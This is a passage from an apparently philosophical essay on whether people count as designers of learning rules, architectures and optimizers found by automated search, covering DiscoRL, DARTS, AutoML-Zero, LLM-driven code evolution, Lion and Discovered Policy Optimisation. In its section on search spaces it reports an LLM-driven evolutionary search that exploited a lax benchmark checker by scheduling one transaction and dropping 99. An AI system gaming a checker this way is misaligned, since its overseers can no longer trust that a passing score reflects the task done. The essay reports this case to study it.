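The search also determined what the meta-network keeps in its memory, which carries over from one update to the next throughout an agent's life. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined this memory in Disco103. The main test used Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by a factor between 0.001 and 1,000. Agents did well across the whole range when the memory worked normally, but only at factors of 1 or more when Luo reset it to zero after each update.

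Luo then copied memories between agents. At the smallest reward scale, a new agent scored 0.93 out of 1 with a fixed memory from another agent at that scale. With a fixed memory from an agent whose rewards were a million times larger, it scored 0.02. The memory apparently stores information about the size of rewards, at least in Catch. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents coped with all five reward scales Luo tried, with or without the memory. Even if someone at DeepMind hoped for a use like this, they only provided the memory, and the search determined what went into it.

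### What people chose and what they left open

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the hand-made parts of the rule include the agent's architecture, the q and p outputs, the form of the loss and the recipe for the outer loop. But most parts of the rule combine a decision made by people with one made by the search.

| Part of the rule | What people chose | What they left to the search |
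|---|---|---|
| Action value q and auxiliary prediction p | Their meaning and target formulas | How far the policy's targets depend on them |
| Predictions y and z | Their size, and that only z depends on the action | Their meaning and their use |
| Bootstrapping | The formula for q, and the presence of later predictions among the inputs | Whether and how the targets for π, y and z use those later predictions |
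| Network inputs | Rewards, episode endings and the agent's outputs, but not the screen | How much each input matters |
| Lifetime memory | Its size and the fact that it persists | What it stores |
| Reward | The game's own score, both as an input and as the meta-objective | Which behaviour in the agents the rule encourages on the way to it |

The team also repeated the search with parts missing and compared the resulting rules on Atari. Rules without y and z performed worse, so the undefined predictions contribute something. Rules without the action value also performed worse, so the search did not make up for the loss of a concept that people had worked out decades earlier. Because each rule came from a separate search, the comparisons show what a search can achieve without a given part, but they can't divide Disco57's score into a human share and a discovered share.

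A variant of Learned Policy Gradient provides a cleaner comparison. Oh, Hessel and colleagues fixed the meaning of the prediction y by replacing it with an ordinary value function, and searched only for the way to update the policy. The search became more stable, but the rule it found was much worse than the original and not clearly better than the hand-designed A2C.

Gaspard's untrained meta-network had all of the hand-made structure, including a proper formula for q, but its weights were random. On the artificial games, agents that learned from it finished within 0.01 of random play, on a scale where DQN scores 1. The hand-made structure alone was therefore nowhere near enough to make a working rule. Better random weights might exist, but we can't tell from one untrained network how hard they would be to find.

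### The descriptions under which the team designed it

For a fair number of Disco57's features, Anscombe's question "Why?" has a good answer. The rule works with any kind of screen because the team withheld the screen from the meta-network, so that the rule would carry over to other environments. The agent learns action values because the team thought this would free y and z for something new. So the team intentionally designed "a rule that trains agents to earn reward" and "a rule that does not depend on what the game looks like". This meets the condition for giving a team credit for a design in outline, because these descriptions include more than the fact that the rule scores well.

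It is harder to say whether the team intended bootstrapping from y and z. They made it possible and looked for it afterwards, but the search could have settled on a rule that ignored later predictions. The history of the method suggests that they did more than hope for it. In 2020 the agents updated their parameters after every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000, and Oh, Hessel and colleagues explained that y would therefore have to carry long-term information for the rule to succeed. When the search proved unstable, partly because y had to acquire a useful meaning, they added terms to the meta-objective that kept y from becoming too definite and the updates from becoming too large. By Bratman's test, then, they also intended "a rule whose predictions concern the distant future", at least for Learned Policy Gradient.

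The designers' intention does not extend to what y predicts. The only available explanation for why y in Disco57 carries information about the policy's future entropy is that the meta-gradient led there, presumably because agents with such predictions earned more reward. That explanation identifies a cause, but nobody on the team had a reason for choosing entropy over some other quantity.

The researchers set out to find new kinds of prediction and found some, but they had no particular kind in mind, so they didn't intend the specific contents of y. They left y blank on purpose and could give a reason for doing so, but that was not a reason for the contents it ended up with.

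The way people try to improve these rules fits the reading that the design intention for y and z is displaced. To get a better rule than Disco57, the team added environments and ran the search again rather than editing the meaning of y. Gaspard, whose rule fell short of DQN, suspected too little variety in the games, too little training or agents that were too small, and did not point to a mistake in any particular target. Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues had anticipated this change in 2020, when they wrote that research might shift from developing algorithms by hand to building the right set of environments.

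Two of the accounts of a design intention therefore apply to DiscoRL, each to a different part of the rule. The team designed the rule's frame in outline, but for y and z they designed only the search. DiscoRL doesn't support the idea that the intention passed to whatever did the searching. In a commentary published with the paper, Lehman (2025) described the meta-gradient as a line of small, empirically driven improvements rather than insight or a varied exploration of ideas. Lehman credited the main conceptual advance to people, who found a way to express learning rules that was broad enough to include new ones and smooth enough to search.

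Only the designed parts can be wrong in their own right. If an agent's value q for a situation is 5 and the situation leads to an average reward of 8, q is wrong, even if the agent plays well. A person can find this error without looking at the score, because people decided what q is supposed to be. If y no longer spikes before large rewards in some new game, that might be a fault, or it might be how the rule works in games of that kind. Because nobody decided what y is supposed to be, the only way to find out is to see whether the agents earn less reward.

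## How much of the result was already in the search space

The designers of a search decide what it can find. DiscoRL could only return rules that fitted the form its team had set, and Chalmers's evolutionary search could only return weighted sums of ten quantities. This suggests that the winning option is the work of the people who drew up the options. Architecture search is a good place to test that view, since researchers have repeatedly compared the results of a search with those of a random pick from the same options.

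### Three ways to search for an architecture

Neural architecture search uses an outer loop to choose a network's operations and the connections between them. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) uses a small recurrent network, called the controller, to generate an architecture one choice at a time. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller picks the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. The program builds that network, trains it for 50 passes through the data and measures its accuracy on held-out images. The controller's reward is this accuracy cubed.

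After each batch of architectures, the program adjusts the controller:

change in the controller ∝ (reward − running average of past rewards) × (slope of the log-probability of the choices made)

Suppose the controller gives each filter height a probability of 0.25 and picks a height of 3, and the resulting network reaches 94% accuracy. The reward is the cube of the accuracy, or about 0.83. If past rewards averaged 0.73, this one is 0.1 higher, and one step of size 1 on the controller's raw scores raises the probability of height 3 to about 0.27. The method gives every other choice in the architecture the same credit, whether or not it helped, so it needs many samples. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time. According to a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), their work used 800 GPUs for two weeks.

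The best network found in "Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%, just ahead of a similar hand-designed network at 3.74%.

Evolution works on architectures much as it did on Chalmers's learning rules, and it can be just as expensive as a controller. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, list one evolutionary search at 3,150 GPU-days and cut their own to about four by making the choices gradual. For each connection in the network, DARTS runs all the candidate operations and adds up their outputs, using weights that sum to 1:

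weight of an operation = exp(its α) / sum of exp(α) over all the candidates

With three candidates and every α at 0, each weight is 1/3. If one α rises to 1, its weight becomes 0.58 and the other two fall to 0.21. The outer loop adjusts the α's by gradient descent to lower the loss on held-out data, and the inner loop trains the network's ordinary parameters on the rest of the data. At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest weights, deletes the others and trains the resulting network from scratch.

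### Counting the designs in a cell

DARTS doesn't lay out a whole network. It designs a small module called a cell, and code that people wrote stacks copies of it.

Take a toy cell with two inputs, A and B, and two internal nodes. Each node draws on two earlier points and applies one of three operations to each: a convolution (which applies filters), pooling (which summarises neighbouring values) or a skip (which passes its input on unchanged). Node 1 has to use A and B, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 possible forms. Node 2 can use any two of A, B and node 1. That makes three pairs with nine forms each, or 27. There are therefore 9 × 27 = 243 cells, and eight symbols are enough to write one down:

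node 1: A convolution, B pooling; node 2: A skip, node 1 convolution

The real image cell has four internal nodes and seven possible operations. There are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to choose the pairs of inputs and 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, ways to choose the operations, which makes roughly a billion possible cells. DARTS searches for two kinds of cell at once, one of which shrinks the image, so the space contains about 10¹⁸ designs.

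A patient person could look through all 243 toy cells and so consider the winner before the search selected it. Nobody could look through 10¹⁸ candidates. Liu and colleagues considered each operation on their list, but not all the combinations of them.

All of these designs have a lot in common, though. Liu and colleagues decided, mostly following earlier searches, that the final network would have 20 cells, that the shrinking cells would sit one third and two thirds of the way through, and that every node would keep exactly two inputs. If this shared structure accounts for most of the performance, a design picked at random from the space should do nearly as well as the one the search finds.

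### Search against random picks

Zoph and Le reported that their controller beat random search at designing a language model. DARTS also beat random search, but the comparison included only 24 random designs for images and 8 for text. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran random search in the same search spaces as DARTS, with about as much computing time.

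They tried two versions. In one, the program trained random architectures briefly and repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training, which let it try more than 700 image networks and more than 300 language networks. In the other, all the candidates shared one set of weights, so the program could score thousands of them with little computation before training the best from scratch. The text benchmark was Penn Treebank, where the score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between. Lower is better in both columns.

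| Search in the DARTS spaces | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as the DARTS team ran it | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 2.78% | 55.9 |

DARTS kept a small lead on images. On text, where lower scores are better, the ranking depends on luck, because a second run of random search with shared weights did worse, scoring 56.5. A hand-designed network scored 54.4, better than all of them, although it had a more elaborate output layer.

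Random search still uses the score, since it keeps the best of hundreds of designs. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed even that. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight architectures blindly from the same space, trained both groups in the same way and compared the averages:

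relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

The forty results ranged from −3.44 to +2.87. Thirteen were negative, meaning the search did worse than random picks. Only one method beat random picks on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. The choice of training recipe changed accuracy by more than three percentage points, while the best gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69. When they replaced the operations with a deliberately worse list, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so even the choice of operations mattered little. They thought the structure of the cells was probably important.

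These figures understate what a search can add, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to its ceiling. The best of the 214 designs has an error rate of 2.44%, nearly a fifth lower than the average random design's 2.97%. But if a random pick does almost as well as a search, most of what makes the network good must come from the features all the designs share, which people designed.

This shows that people are responsible for the network being good, but not that they chose this particular network, so it supports the simple view of authorship less than it seems to. If hundreds of different cells do about equally well, the score hardly explains the winner's wiring. Chance explains most of it, and a result of chance reflects a designer's reasons no more than a result of gradient descent does.

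### Starting from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove expert-made structure from the search space. Their search evolves whole learning algorithms as programs with three parts, Setup, Predict and Learn, which all start empty. The programs can use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The team deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. In each cycle, the search takes the best of a random handful of algorithms, adds a copy with a random change, such as a new instruction, and removes the oldest algorithm in the population.

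Good designs are very rare in this search space. On simple linear data, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-designed method, even after the team had limited the programs to the operations and lengths of known solutions. For other simple tasks, the figure could be one in a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks, with random search finding nothing on nonlinear data.

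One way to compare this with DARTS is to count how many times a search must halve the space before only good designs are left. If one design in 10 million is good, it takes about 23 halvings, and if one in 10¹² is good, it takes about 40. In the DARTS space, the 214 random designs suggest that reaching 96% accuracy takes no halvings, while matching the best of the 214 takes about eight. The size of the search's contribution therefore depends partly on how good a design has to be.

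For the nonlinear test, Real and colleagues labelled the data with small random networks. When the search used a single task, evolution wrote that network's weights into the program. With up to 100 tasks, each needing different weights, it found a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network. As with Chalmers's delta rule, this is less surprising than it sounds, because the team had again restricted the operations to those that such a network needs.

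The next result is harder to attribute to the search space. The team restored the long list of operations and used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes as tasks. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs. The best one reached 84.06% on the final test, against 82.22% for the hand-designed network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradient to a standard length and summed its weights over the course of training. Researchers already knew similar techniques, but the list didn't include them. The team did supply multiplication and random numbers, but that is a weak basis for calling them the algorithm's authors.

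The team's choice of tasks still strongly influenced the result. A step size that shrinks over time appeared in all 30 runs when training lasted 10 passes, and in 3 of 30 when it lasted 100. On tasks with ten classes, 24 of 30 runs set the step size from the average of the network's weights. None of the comparison runs did, and the team did not know why.

They also acknowledged that their own habits had shaped the search space. The programs in it handle one example at a time, for simplicity, so the search could not discover batch normalisation, a common technique that uses statistics from many examples at once, even though nobody set out to exclude it. Because a search space can have features its designers did not intend, it is not a reliable record of their intentions.

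### When a language model writes the candidates

Many recent searches, of which AlphaEvolve is the best known, have a language model write candidate programs. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two much simpler procedures on nine mathematical problems. All three used models from the same family and had a budget of $20 per problem. The first simple procedure asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second also showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it did so on six.

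One problem was to find the lowest possible value of a certain bound. All three methods had improved it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also made a difference. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its earlier published result in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

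This resembles the DARTS result, but here the samples are drawn independently from a language model. The model's training makes good designs common, as the hand-made cell does in DARTS. Each sample is therefore an educated attempt, whereas a random program in AutoML-Zero is almost always useless. The people who set up the search usually didn't train the model, so a strong random baseline no longer shows that they deserve the credit.

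The choice of model affects the outcome. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop, from the same starting populations, on eight tasks. Models that were about equally good at solving the tasks in one attempt sometimes had very different final results. The most successful models tended to make frequent small improvements.

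It is harder to establish whether the design of the loop matters. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, using the same language model and 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. The ranking changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX came last when judged on one run and first when judged on the best of 40. Papers usually report a single run, which can therefore make the wrong strategy look best. The study mainly compares evolutionary strategies with each other, so despite its title it isn't evidence that evolution contributes nothing.

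Language models now search for architectures as well. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a model writes the full code of an image network, but the team restricted the search to the widths of the layers. Only 20 of 220 candidates were valid. The best reached 31.1% accuracy after one pass of training, against 25.0% for the best network in a starting population made by an ordinary mutation program. But this compares the end of the search with its beginning, so further random mutation might have done equally well.

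### A counterfactual test of authorship

These experiments suggest a general test. Keep the space fixed and change the search, then keep the search and change the space. If the result survives a new search but not a new space, most of the credit belongs to whoever made the space. Where P(S, M) is the performance that method M reaches in space S:

contribution of the search = P(S, M) − P(S, random picks)

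contribution of the space = P(S, M) − P(another space, M)

| Case | New search, same space | New space, same search |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS on CIFAR-10 | Random search comes within 0.3 points | Worse operations cost random designs 0.18 points |
| Gideoni and colleagues' bound | All three methods reach 0.3521 | All three methods reach 0.3482 |
| AutoML-Zero on nonlinear data | Random search finds nothing | Not tried, but without the right operations evolution would fail too |

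For the bound, the test clearly shows that the result came from the reformulation. For DARTS, neither change matters much, because both leave the stacked cells and the training recipe in place. The test can only measure the contribution of things that someone has varied. In AutoML-Zero, the result requires both the search and the space, so the test would give each of them full credit, and there is no sensible way to divide that credit. The answer also depends on the budget, since random search finds anything the space contains if it has enough time.

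### What a space contains without anyone having foreseen it

The more serious problem is that the test measures only performance, while a designer also intends a thing to work in a particular way. The test handles the case of a keyboard well. A keyboard can produce any novel, although its maker wrote none of them, and the test accounts for this because a different typist would probably produce nonsense, or else a different book.

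The test works less well for a kaleidoscope. Every turn produces a pretty pattern, so the test credits the maker, who did arrange the mirrors to have that effect but never had this particular pattern in mind. AutoML-Zero's search space is more like the keyboard, and the DARTS space is more like the kaleidoscope. In both cases, the designers intended at most what the options in the space have in common.

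One of the tasks Oved and colleagues used, from an existing benchmark, was to write a program that orders 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The benchmark's checker made sure that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. In two of its 40 runs, a strategy called AdaEvolve found programs that scheduled one transaction and dropped the other 99. The best of these scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled all 100 scored 4,386. The checker had allowed such programs from the start, but the benchmark's makers would hardly claim them as their own designs, so defining the options is not enough to make someone the author of the result.

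## Rules found first and understood afterwards

If a search produces a program that drops 99 transactions out of 100, anyone who reads it will throw it away. But searches also produce programs worth keeping, and people sometimes study these closely enough to explain every line before using them. They might then intend what the program contains, which they didn't while the search was running.

### Driftwood and a weak glue

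Appropriation means making a found object into one's own artifact by adopting it for a purpose. Juvshik's example is a piece of driftwood that someone carries home from the beach and uses as a wine rack. The owner has at most dusted off the sand, but Juvshik thinks the driftwood is now a real wine rack and that somebody made it.

A person appropriates a piece of driftwood as a wine rack only if they intend to make it one, and not just to use it that way for an evening. A coffee mug that once held down some papers is still a mug. The person also has to do something with the driftwood, since merely thinking of it as a wine rack isn't enough. The object must be able to do the job at least passably, so nobody can appropriate a branch as a combustion engine. In many settings, other people also have to accept the new use, as when the owner's family treats the driftwood as a wine rack and anyone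 who burned it would deserve criticism.

Juvshik explains the Post-it note in the same way. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong industrial adhesive and got one that peeled off. About ten years later, Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of pieces of paper. Juvshik attributes the intention behind the Post-it note to Fry, and holds that nobody would have invented it if everyone had died before Fry had the idea.

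Juvshik suggested in a footnote that people might appropriate what a learning algorithm produces. This helps less than it seems to with a discovered rule, because the team that ran the search already meant to make an optimizer and doesn't need appropriation to have made one. The team lacked an intention about how the optimizer works, and appropriation need not supply it, since none of Juvshik's conditions requires an adopter to know how a thing works. Fry needed to know that the glue would hold paper and release it, but he could ignore the chemistry. Manufacturers have since used several chemically different glues for the same purpose.

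A reasonable extension of the idea is that people adopt a thing under the descriptions they care about and know it fits. If they know only that a rule lowers the loss, they have adopted it as something that lowers the loss. They have also adopted it as a rule that ignores the size of the gradient if they know it does this and keep it partly for that reason. How much a later endorsement covers would then depend on how much the adopters understood.

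### Optimizers that people adopt for their scores

People usually understand least about learned optimizers. In a common design, which Huang and colleagues use as a baseline, a three-layer network handles one parameter at a time. It receives a list of numbers about that parameter, such as its current gradient, a running average of its past gradients and a measure of their typical size. It puts out a direction d and a magnitude m, and the parameter changes as follows:

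new θ = θ − 0.001 × d × exp(0.001 × m)

If d = 2 and m = 0, θ falls by 0.002. To double that step, m would have to rise to about 693. People designed this formula, and one can see a reason for using an exponential, since it is always positive and m therefore cannot reverse the direction of the step. But the values of d and m come from weights that nobody chose.

The attempt that used the most computation was VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022). It adds a second level, a recurrent network that generates the weights of a small network for each block of parameters. The small network then updates those parameters one by one. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that the search for VeLO took roughly ten times the computation used for GPT-3. On 14% of the test tasks, VeLO was more than 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. However, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023)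 points out, users have to specify in advance how long training will last, and VeLO did not generalize to tasks with more than 600 million parameters.

Celo2, an optimizer from Moudgil and colleagues that took far less compute to train than VeLO, did carry over to such tasks. On a large image-recognition task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. People designed much of what surrounds its network, including a step borrowed from Muon that evens out the update to each weight matrix.

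Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, even gives the network a hand-designed rule to copy. The outer loop scores it on

(1 − α) × (mismatch with AdamW or Muon) + α × (loss on the task)

and α rises from 0 to 1 during the search. The network therefore begins as an imitator and ends up free to depart from its model wherever that lowers the loss. This took less than 7 GPU-hours. A Celo2 network trained in this way beat AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, on every test. It also beat Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon stayed ahead at 1.3 billion.

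These teams can give reasons for the parts they built. Huang and colleagues, for example, had the network imitate an existing rule because the search was unstable otherwise. But the teams kept one set of network weights over another because it scored better. *OPTScientist* (2026) still describes learned optimizers as often difficult to interpret. Someone who adopts Celo2 because it trains large models well therefore endorses its results, but that doesn't make the method intended.

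Some designs make a learned optimizer's method easier to see. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, trained a network that outputs one weight for each of several averages of past gradients. The weights show how much the network relies on recent gradients and how much on older ones, but not why. In one run the weights differed from the closest match to Adam's step, and switching to Adam at that point led to a final training loss of 0.30 instead of 0.25.

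### Taking a learned optimizer apart

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what such networks compute. They trained recurrent optimizers on four small problems, from linear regression to a digit-recognition network with 82,250 parameters. The optimizers received only the gradient as input. On each problem, the best learned optimizer beat three hand-designed ones, although the team had tuned each of those by trying 2,500 combinations of settings.

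In one analysis, they froze the optimizer's memory, fed in different gradients and plotted the resulting change in the parameter. For plain gradient descent, this gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. For the learned optimizers, the line flattened out at both ends, so a huge gradient caused only a moderately large step. Engineers deliberately produce the same effect with gradient clipping.

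The team also looked for states in which the memory stays still when the gradient is zero. Near such a state, simple linear equations describe the network well, and part of its memory follows

new v = β × old v + α × gradient + constant

Apart from the constant, this is momentum, a technique people have used since the 1960s. If β = 0.9, a gradient still has about 35% of its original influence after ten steps. Some of the learned optimizers had exactly the same β as the best hand-tuned momentum and performed equally well.

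On two of the four problems, the memory also drifted on its own, which changed the learning rate over time as hand-written schedules do. Large gradients lowered the learning rate, as they do in some hand-designed methods, but through a mechanism new to the team. On the digit network, different layers got different learning rates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warned that this last finding was only a correlation, and that they still had no "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together.

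Learning how the optimizers work didn't mean the team intended them to work that way, just as a zoologist who finds out what a porcupine's spines do didn't intend the spines. Intention requires both understanding a mechanism and adopting it, and with Celo2 the understanding was missing. But the team also suggested that someone might extract a compact optimizer from these mechanisms, and that person would have to decide which ones to keep.

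### Lion, a program that people tidied up

People made decisions of that kind about Lion, an optimizer found by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They evolved optimizers as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. The population began as 1,000 copies of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. None of two million random programs was as good as AdamW. The search mutated and selected programs much as AutoML-Zero's did, and the team then tested promising ones on larger and larger tasks. The search and testing took about 3,000 chip-days.

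Software removed the lines that had no effect on the output, which usually made up about 70% of a program by the end of a search. The remaining code was still odd, and people simplified it further.

| In the program | What people did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the gradient, then its arcsine | Removed both | Quality did not drop |
| A hyperbolic cosine, stored in m | Removed it | The next step overwrites m |
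| m divided by the square root of m² | Replaced it with the sign of m | The result is the same |
| Two running averages, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Merged them into one, with 0.99 | One average can do the work of both |

The last row includes a small choice to round the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which changes their product from 0.997 to 0.99. An average with a factor of 0.997 covers more than 300 steps, and one with 0.99 covers about 100. So the default setting that people released differs noticeably from the one that evolution produced.

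*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) writes the final rule as three equations. With the default settings, they are:

direction = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × gradient)

new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × gradient

new θ = θ − η × (direction + λ × θ)

Here m is the running average of gradients and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Suppose m = −0.02, the new gradient is 0.1, and we ignore the decay. The sum in the first line is −0.008, so the direction is −1 and θ rises by η, although the new gradient alone would have lowered it. If the gradient is 0.2 instead, the sum is 0.002 and θ falls by η. A gradient of 20 also lowers θ by only η.

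Goldie and colleagues call Lion interpretable, and these three lines are easy to follow, but their effect over a whole training run is harder to understand. Chen, Liang and colleagues offered the intuition that taking the sign adds noise, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In support, they reported that an image model trained with Lion made more errors on its training data than one trained with AdamW, but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images.

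In October 2023, eight months after Lion appeared, Chen, Liu and colleagues gave a different account in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization*. They argued that Lion looks for the lowest loss among models in which no parameter exceeds 1/λ in absolute value. Part of this follows from the formula. If λ = 0.5, the bound is 2. For a parameter at 3, the bracket in the last equation is 1.5 plus or minus 1, which is positive either way, so the parameter shrinks whatever the gradient is. The weight decay came from AdamW, which people designed, and the sign came from the search, but nobody had planned their combined effect.

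The bound doesn't always matter. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that if the parameters start small and the decay is weak enough for the length of the run, no parameter ever gets beyond three quarters of the bound.

### From a network to a formula

Chris Lu, Jakub Grudzien Kuba and colleagues went further in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, since they replaced the rule they had found with one they wrote themselves. Their search covered part of a family of reinforcement learning rules called Mirror Learning. For each action, such a rule tries to increase

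r × A − f(r, A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average. The penalty f, called the drift, discourages large changes. If f is never negative, and if both f and its slope are zero when r = 1, then in theory the policy never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal. PPO, a standard hand-designed rule, belongs to this family.

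Lu and colleagues made f a small neural network. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains how the network's structure guarantees the conditions whatever its weights are. For example, all its inputs are zero at r = 1 and it has no constant terms, so its output is also zero there. The team therefore intended the guarantee before the search began. They also gave the network few inputs, partly because more would have made the result harder to analyse. The search started near PPO and used one simulated robot, the four-legged Ant. After two days on four GPUs, it produced Learnt Policy Optimisation.

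To understand it, they plotted how strongly the rule pushes an action's probability up or down at different values of r and A. Two features seemed to account for most of its success. When an action is good and has already become more likely, the push weakens. When an action looks bad and has already become much less likely, the push reverses and makes it more likely again, which the team called rollback. They then wrote a formula with both features:

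f = x − 2 tanh(x/2), with x = (r − 1) × A, if A is positive or zero

f = x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6), with x = log(r) × A, if A is negative

In both cases f is 0 wherever the formula would make it negative. For an action with A = −1, the slope of r × A − f is about −0.84 when the action's probability has fallen to r = 0.8 of its old value, so the rule lowers the probability further. At r = 0.5 the slope is about +0.34, so the rule raises it. The slope changes sign at roughly r = 0.56. For a good action with A = 1, the slope is 0.94 at r = 1.5 and 0.42 at r = 3, so the rule still raises the probability but less strongly, whereas PPO stops raising it at a fixed threshold.

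The team explained that rollback keeps an agent from giving up on actions that only look poor at the moment, so the agent goes on exploring. The learned network also had sharp spikes in its push around r = 1. Adding these to the formula didn't improve performance, so the team left them out and guessed that they came from the way the network was built. The formula matched the learned rule and beat PPO on the simulated robots. The team named the formula *Discovered* Policy Optimisation "because we have not derived it".

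### Is this just design by trial?

An engineer who tries fifty wing shapes, keeps the best and then works out why it flies well has designed a wing, even if the best shape began as a drawing mistake. Lu and colleagues did something similar. They chose which features to keep, the form of the equations and the two constants. They can give a reason when asked why the formula makes some bad actions more likely again, as Anscombe's test requires. They also tried to reproduce rollback and checked that they had succeeded, which is how Bratman expects someone with an intention to behave. So they intentionally designed a rule with rollback, even though they hadn't thought of rollback before the search.

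The case for Lion is weaker, but better than it first looks. The search also found other programs, some of which resembled known optimizers, and the team chose Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its performance. It uses less memory than AdamW because it stores only one running average per parameter instead of two. For one image model, this halved the minimum number of chips needed, from 16 to 8.

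It would also be unfair to demand a full explanation before adopting a rule, because people don't have one for the rules they write themselves. Muon was already in use when *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) applied the theory developed for Lion to it and found that, with weight decay, Muon limits how far a weight matrix can stretch its input. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) suggests that AdamW imposes the same bound on parameters as Lion, although there is no proof that it converges. People designed both Muon and AdamW, so late understanding doesn't mean that a rule had no designer.

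However, the reasons people give afterwards for a rule may not be why they keep it. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolved sign-based rule. The search had removed one of Adam's corrections and added a warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training. The paper suggests that the two may serve the same purpose. This may well be true, but the search did not use that explanation and would have selected the rule without it.

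People would probably keep using Lion even if the noise explanation turned out to be false. Google was using it in the model behind its search advertising before anyone had described the bound. In a GitHub discussion, one user found Lion a bit worse than AdamW on a large image-and-text model, and another had heard that it converges faster but generalizes worse. Both comments are about Lion's results and would stand whether or not the explanation is right.

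Hand-designed rules can fail this test too, since few people would abandon Adam if someone refuted the argument for one of its terms. But that argument explains why Adam has the term, while Lion would take signs even if nobody had ever thought about noise. Endorsing a feature later doesn't change the fact that the search selected it, but *keeping* the feature can be a person's choice if they know about it and would act if it were missing. Rollback and Lion's low memory use meet both conditions. Lion's bound did not in February 2023, because the team didn't know it existed.

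Once people know about such an effect, they can also decide against it. *Cautious Weight Decay* aims to keep the benefits of weight decay without the hidden change to what training minimizes. Someone who reads about the bound and keeps using Lion has at least accepted it. But if they would not mind losing the bound, they only foresee it and do not intend it, as with the heat in the machine room.

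### Models trained before the explanation

MosaicML released the language model MPT-7B in May 2023, as Willison noted in *5th May 2023*, after nine and a half days of training that cost about $200,000. According to Wolfe, in *Democratizing AI*, the company used Lion instead of AdamW because it made training more stable. The explanation of Lion in terms of a bound came out five months after the release, so MosaicML presumably didn't know that the rule it had used pulls back any parameter larger than 1/λ.

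Even if the company had read the theory that October and approved of it, it would not have intended the bound all along. Later events do change which descriptions fit an earlier action, but they don't change the intention behind it. A person who planted a sapling in 1950 may turn out to have planted the tallest oak in the county, but they didn't do so intentionally, since in 1950 they couldn't have had that as a reason. In the same way, it became possible in October to describe MosaicML's training run as a search within a bound, but nobody had run it for that purpose.

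Even if the company would have approved had it known, that doesn't amount to a choice, since people can approve of a friend's choice of house without having chosen it themselves. Juvshik's account gives the same answer, because it requires the maker's intention to exist by the time the artifact does. Fry's idea led to Post-it notes from then on, but Silver's work ten years earlier remained a failed attempt at a strong glue.

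Later endorsement can apply to future training runs. Anyone who has read the theory can set λ to 0.1 intending that no parameter in the new model settles above 10. If a model already exists, they can decide to keep using it given what they now know, but that intention is about the model's use and dates from the decision.

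## When the search is done by a language model that gives reasons

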